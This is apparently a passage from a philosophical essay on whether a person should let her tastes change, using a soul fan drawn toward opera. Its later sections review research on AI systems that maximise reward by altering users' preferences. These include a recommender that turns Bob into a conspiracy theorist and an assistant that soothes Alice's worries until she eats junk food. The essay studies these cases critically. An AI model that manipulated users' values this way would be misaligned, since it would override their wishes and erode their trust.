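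Paul's own solution is to value discovery for its own sake. She thinks a person can rationally choose a new life to find out what it is like, whether it turns out well or badly. This doesn't help someone choose between two discoveries, such as getting into opera and getting into metal. Bykvist adds that he doesn't care about discovery for its own sake, and doubts that this makes him irrational.

### Whether a new taste is transformative

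Paul's main example is having a child, and most new tastes seem small by comparison. People who taste durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time learn something they couldn't have known beforehand, but it doesn't usually change what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people considered moral character and personality most central to who someone is, and someone who takes up opera probably keeps both.

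People can also judge many new works by familiar ones. In Zimmerman and Ullman's example, a person who has eaten green and red grapes can make an informed decision about trying a yellow one. A soul fan who has never heard gospel is in much the same position. For bigger changes, Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

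Trying a song also carries little risk, since the listener can switch it off. Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that people facing a big decision could act reasonably by easing into it and keeping a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Most listening already works this way. But as Alfano saw, small steps can add up to a large change.

A person may not be able to fully recover an old taste either. Bailey (2023), in *What must be lost*, describes how she adored Rococo art as a child and now loves only symmetry and stark forms. She remembers how strongly she admired Fragonard's *The Swing*, but she can no longer see it as beautiful, because the frills that once charmed her now immediately strike her as awful. She calls this a loss of intelligibility, meaning that her old feeling no longer makes sense to her.

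Smith's change of taste is somewhere in the middle. She came to feel that the girl who hated Joni Mitchell was a different person, but she didn't change her career or her morals. Most acquired tastes probably involve a smaller change, and for them Paul's argument is mainly a warning against trusting the first guess.

### Reaching for a taste

Paul's problem is hardest if a person has to make one decision with full knowledge of what she is choosing. Agnes Callard thinks important changes seldom happen that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her 2018 book, people often aspire to a value they grasp only in part. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur doesn't know at first what to notice in a sip. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, provisional reasons aimed at a good she can't yet fully appreciate. These reasons become clearer as she learns, and each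 step can be rational even though she didn't know at the start what she would end up loving.

Smith's rereading of *Crime and Punishment* fits this account well. Her change of mind about Mitchell doesn't, because she wasn't aspiring to anything in the car and only wanted silence.

For an aspirant, neither row of the table is the right standard. Her earlier self's 40 reflects the taste she is trying to leave, and her later self's 90 reflects one she doesn't have yet. A recommender could still help her if she told it what she was trying to do, for example by treating a skipped aria as a sign of a bad evening rather than of dislike. But she has to do the aspiring herself, which distinguishes aspiration from steering even when both end in the same taste.

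Art can also help people form such aspirations. In "Art and Transformation", the philosopher Antony Aumann considers how art can lead to transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the idea that art extends the imagination, so that people can partly understand experiences they haven't had. Smith's essay is an example. A reader who can't stand Joni Mitchell learns from it something of what it is like to be moved to tears by her. This gives him a reason to listen again that hearing her music had not. But a beautifully written essay could also mislead a reader into wanting a taste that would never suit him.

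### Sour grapes and self-deception

The obvious candidates to judge a change of taste are the present self, the later self, some combination of the two, and people who know both pleasures. Each must consider that a preference may have formed in a bad way.

Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available without the person noticing. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) explains the distinction behind Elster's work between thin and broad theories of rationality. A thin theory takes people's preferences and options as given, while a broad theory also covers whether the beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. A recommender that learns from clicks uses something like the thin theory,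 so it would record the fox's dislike of grapes but not the reason for it.

Arielli repeats Elster's example of Lucy Steele in *Sense and Sensibility*, who moves her affections from Edward to his brother when Edward loses his inheritance, and hides the reason from herself. Adapting can be more appealing than this. In *Aesthetic Disappointment*, Quacchia describes it as a way of coping with disappointing experiences of art. A fan whose favourite band has split up may be better off if she loses interest in concerts she can't attend.

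People can also be wrong about whether they like something. In *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, Melchionne argues that people are unreliable about their own taste because they find it hard to grasp their own aesthetic experience. He also thinks that acquiring a taste can involve self-deception. In *Acquired Taste*, Arielli (2018) gives the example of someone who believes she appreciates contemporary art but only wants to seem sophisticated. He adds that if she really comes to enjoy it through effort and exposure, her enjoyment may be legitimate even if it doesn't last or fit her other tastes.

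### Four possible judges

The present self has the best claim to decide what happens to her this evening, but she is a poor judge of how much she may change. Arielli describes a study by Quoidbach and Gilbert in which some 20,000 people mostly agreed that their tastes had changed, but expected their current ones to last. Elster's objection also applies to the present self. If a service has played her nothing but soul for ten years, her lack of interest in opera may only reflect what it played.

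The later self has at least heard the opera, but she will often approve of whatever made her who she is. A platform could exploit this by turning users into people who are easy to satisfy. She may also be deceiving herself because of the effort she put in. On Bailey's account, a later self who can no longer see what was good about soul music will also underrate it. Bailey cites experiments by Linda Levine and colleagues, which found that people remember past emotions less accurately when their opinions of the events have changed.

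In Richard Pettigrew's account, a person should maximise a weighted sum of the values of her past, present and future selves. Where she can't know her future preferences, she can estimate them from what happened to other people. In the example, the earlier self loses 30 from opera and the later self gains 40, so opera is the better choice if the later self gets more than about 43 per cent of the weight (0.43 × 40 ≈ 0.57 × 30).

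But this assumes that a point means the same to both selves. If the later self just uses bigger numbers, and her scores should be 25 and 45, then with equal weights soul wins by 95 to 85, whereas opera had won by 130 to 120. Pettigrew proposes a way of matching the scales, but whether any such comparison works is still an open question. Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people who have a vote. And the method doesn't filter out sour grapes or self-deception, because it gives an adapted or deluded self a weight like any other.

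John Stuart Mill's test for comparing two pleasures, from *Utilitarianism* (1861), is to ask people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, it is the more valuable. The test excludes Aesop's fox as a judge of the grapes, because he never tasted them. It is harder to decide who qualifies as knowing both pleasures. Suppose 100 soul fans try opera, 70 give up after two hearings, and 27 of the other 30 come to prefer it. Then 90 per cent of those who persisted prefer opera, but only 27 per cent of all who tried it do, so the result depends on whether those who gave up count as judges.

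Those who persisted may also have lost their feeling for soul, as Bailey lost hers for Rococo. She doesn't think such losses are total, because people who feel nostalgic for cheesy pop anthems must remember something of the thrill. Some people also keep two very different sensibilities and move between them. Someone who still loves soul and also loves opera would be the best judge for Mill's purposes, but such a person can only speak for similar people, and may find it easier than others do to enjoy both.

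An older disagreement about value underlies all this. Griffin (2012), in *Against the taste model*, contrasts the view that people desire things because they judge them valuable with the view that things are valuable because people desire them. On the first view, the soul fan's two selves disagree about how good opera is, and either could be mistaken. On the second, each self is right about her own enjoyment, and there may be nothing further for a judge to find out.

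### Eight objectives for a system that changes its users

Engineers must answer this question because a recommendation system has to maximise something. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible objectives. In its model, each of a person's mental states has its own reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

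The table applies the eight objectives to the soul fan. The system plays either soul or opera for ten years. If it plays opera, her taste changes after the first year, and if it does nothing, she keeps playing soul.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Soul | Opera | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever she is each year | 700 | 850 | Opera |
| Final reward | Whoever she ends up as | 700 | 900 | Opera |
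| Initial reward | Whoever she was at the start | 700 | 400 | Soul |
| Natural shifts reward | Whoever she would have been without the system | 700 | 400 | Soul |
| Constrained real-time reward | Whoever she is each year, but the system may not alter her tastes | 700 | Ruled out | Soul |
| Myopic reward | Her present self, for the next year only | 70 | 40 | Soul |
| Privileged reward, earlier self chosen | The self that the designers trust | 700 | 400 | Soul |
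| Privileged reward, later self chosen | The self that the designers trust | 500 | 900 | Opera |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each with a veto | 700 and 500 | 400 and 900 | Soul |

Real-time reward seems to give a sensible answer here, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can also lead a system to change someone against his current wishes. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. The system breaks even after two theories and is 100 points ahead after three, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. The soul fan's scores follow the same pattern, with opera trailing soul 130 to 140 after two years and leading 220 to 210 after three.

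Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with only one possible change, which is permanent. If the person would give higher average scores in the long run after changing, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

Final reward is worse still, because the system then converts Bob even when it looks only one step ahead, since he is already a believer when he gives the score. In another example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her later requests for junk food. For an assistant trained to satisfy the later Alice, it may be easier to soothe her worries about her health until she is happily eating fast food.

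Under initial reward, the system would leave Bob alone unless he started out as a conspiracy theorist. In that case, it would keep him one and pull him back if he ever lost interest. Initial reward can also lead the system to change people it was supposed to leave as they were. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one. It then keeps encouraging him, because it counts only the scores given by Derek as he was at the start.

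Natural shifts reward allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but it misses improvements that need the system's help, and it can still make Derek miserable. The constrained objective rules out influence altogether, which leaves the system nothing to do in most of the examples. A myopic system can still do harm, because it will please the user now with clickbait and lose her trust later. Privileged reward works well if the designers pick the right self to judge, but the original problem was how to pick that self.

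Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system act only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as inaction. Among the actions that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. This protects Bob, but it also stops the system from leading the soul fan to love opera, because her current self scores opera below soul. If she had scored opera at 70, the same as soul, it would have passed. So the rule permits discovered tastes and painless changes, but forbids almost any change that a person has to suffer through first.

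Opera and conspiracy theories can thus have the same structure of scores. Carroll and colleagues found that they could make influence seem good or bad by changing the story but not the mathematics. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs facts that aren't in the scores, such as whether the material is true or the person asked for it.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at how the change came about. A system should follow changes that reflect well-formed preferences, such as those the person has thought over, and might ignore random variation. That seems reasonable for moral opinions, but it would exclude Smith's change of taste, because she didn't come to love Mitchell by thinking it over. Even a careful system may affect the opinions it consults. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that people are more likely to trust a strongly aligned system, which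 makes it more likely to shape their values.

Carroll and colleagues use invented cases to show that the eight objectives can fail, not to estimate how often they do. They also assume that the designer knows every self's scores, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. But their model has no direct way to express a preference about being changed. If Smith had told a recommender in the record shop that she wished she could get into Talking Heads, that would probably have been more useful than any of her scores. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful, because people find acceptable ways to help each other through changes without a theory of how to do it.

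### The contented listener

The soul fan described at the start was getting 70 points a year. She may know that opera exists, feel no curiosity about it and rightly think she isn't missing anything she cares about. By her own scores, she would lose 30 points a year by taking it up. Bykvist's doubts about the value of discovery also support her, since it isn't irrational to prefer a good thing you have to the chance of finding out about another.

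Even if her later self would be happier, the soul fan can fairly say that a life with more enjoyment in it isn't automatically the one she has most reason to want, as Nguyen said of his dinners. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should try to believe in God for the sake of infinite happiness. Rebecca Chan points out that if faith turned a person into someone else, the believer's happiness would not benefit the unbeliever who made the bet. A taste for opera seldom changes anyone that much, so the soul fan can't dismiss her later pleasure as a stranger's.

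Elster's objection applies to her only if her contentment depends on not having had the choice. A service could check this by offering her some opera, perhaps with an introduction explaining what to listen for. If she still wants soul after hearing a few pieces, it would be presumptuous to call that sour grapes. Her contentment is real even if she has never heard any opera, but then it is weak evidence of what she would choose. She may also refuse to try it, as one of Porcaro and colleagues' interviewees did with some genres. A platform would need a better reason to keep playing her opera for her own good than a forecast that she will be grateful later.

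The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. If the same duty holds for smaller changes, a service shouldn't push opera on a contented fan of soul music or hide it from someone who has said she wants to learn to love it.
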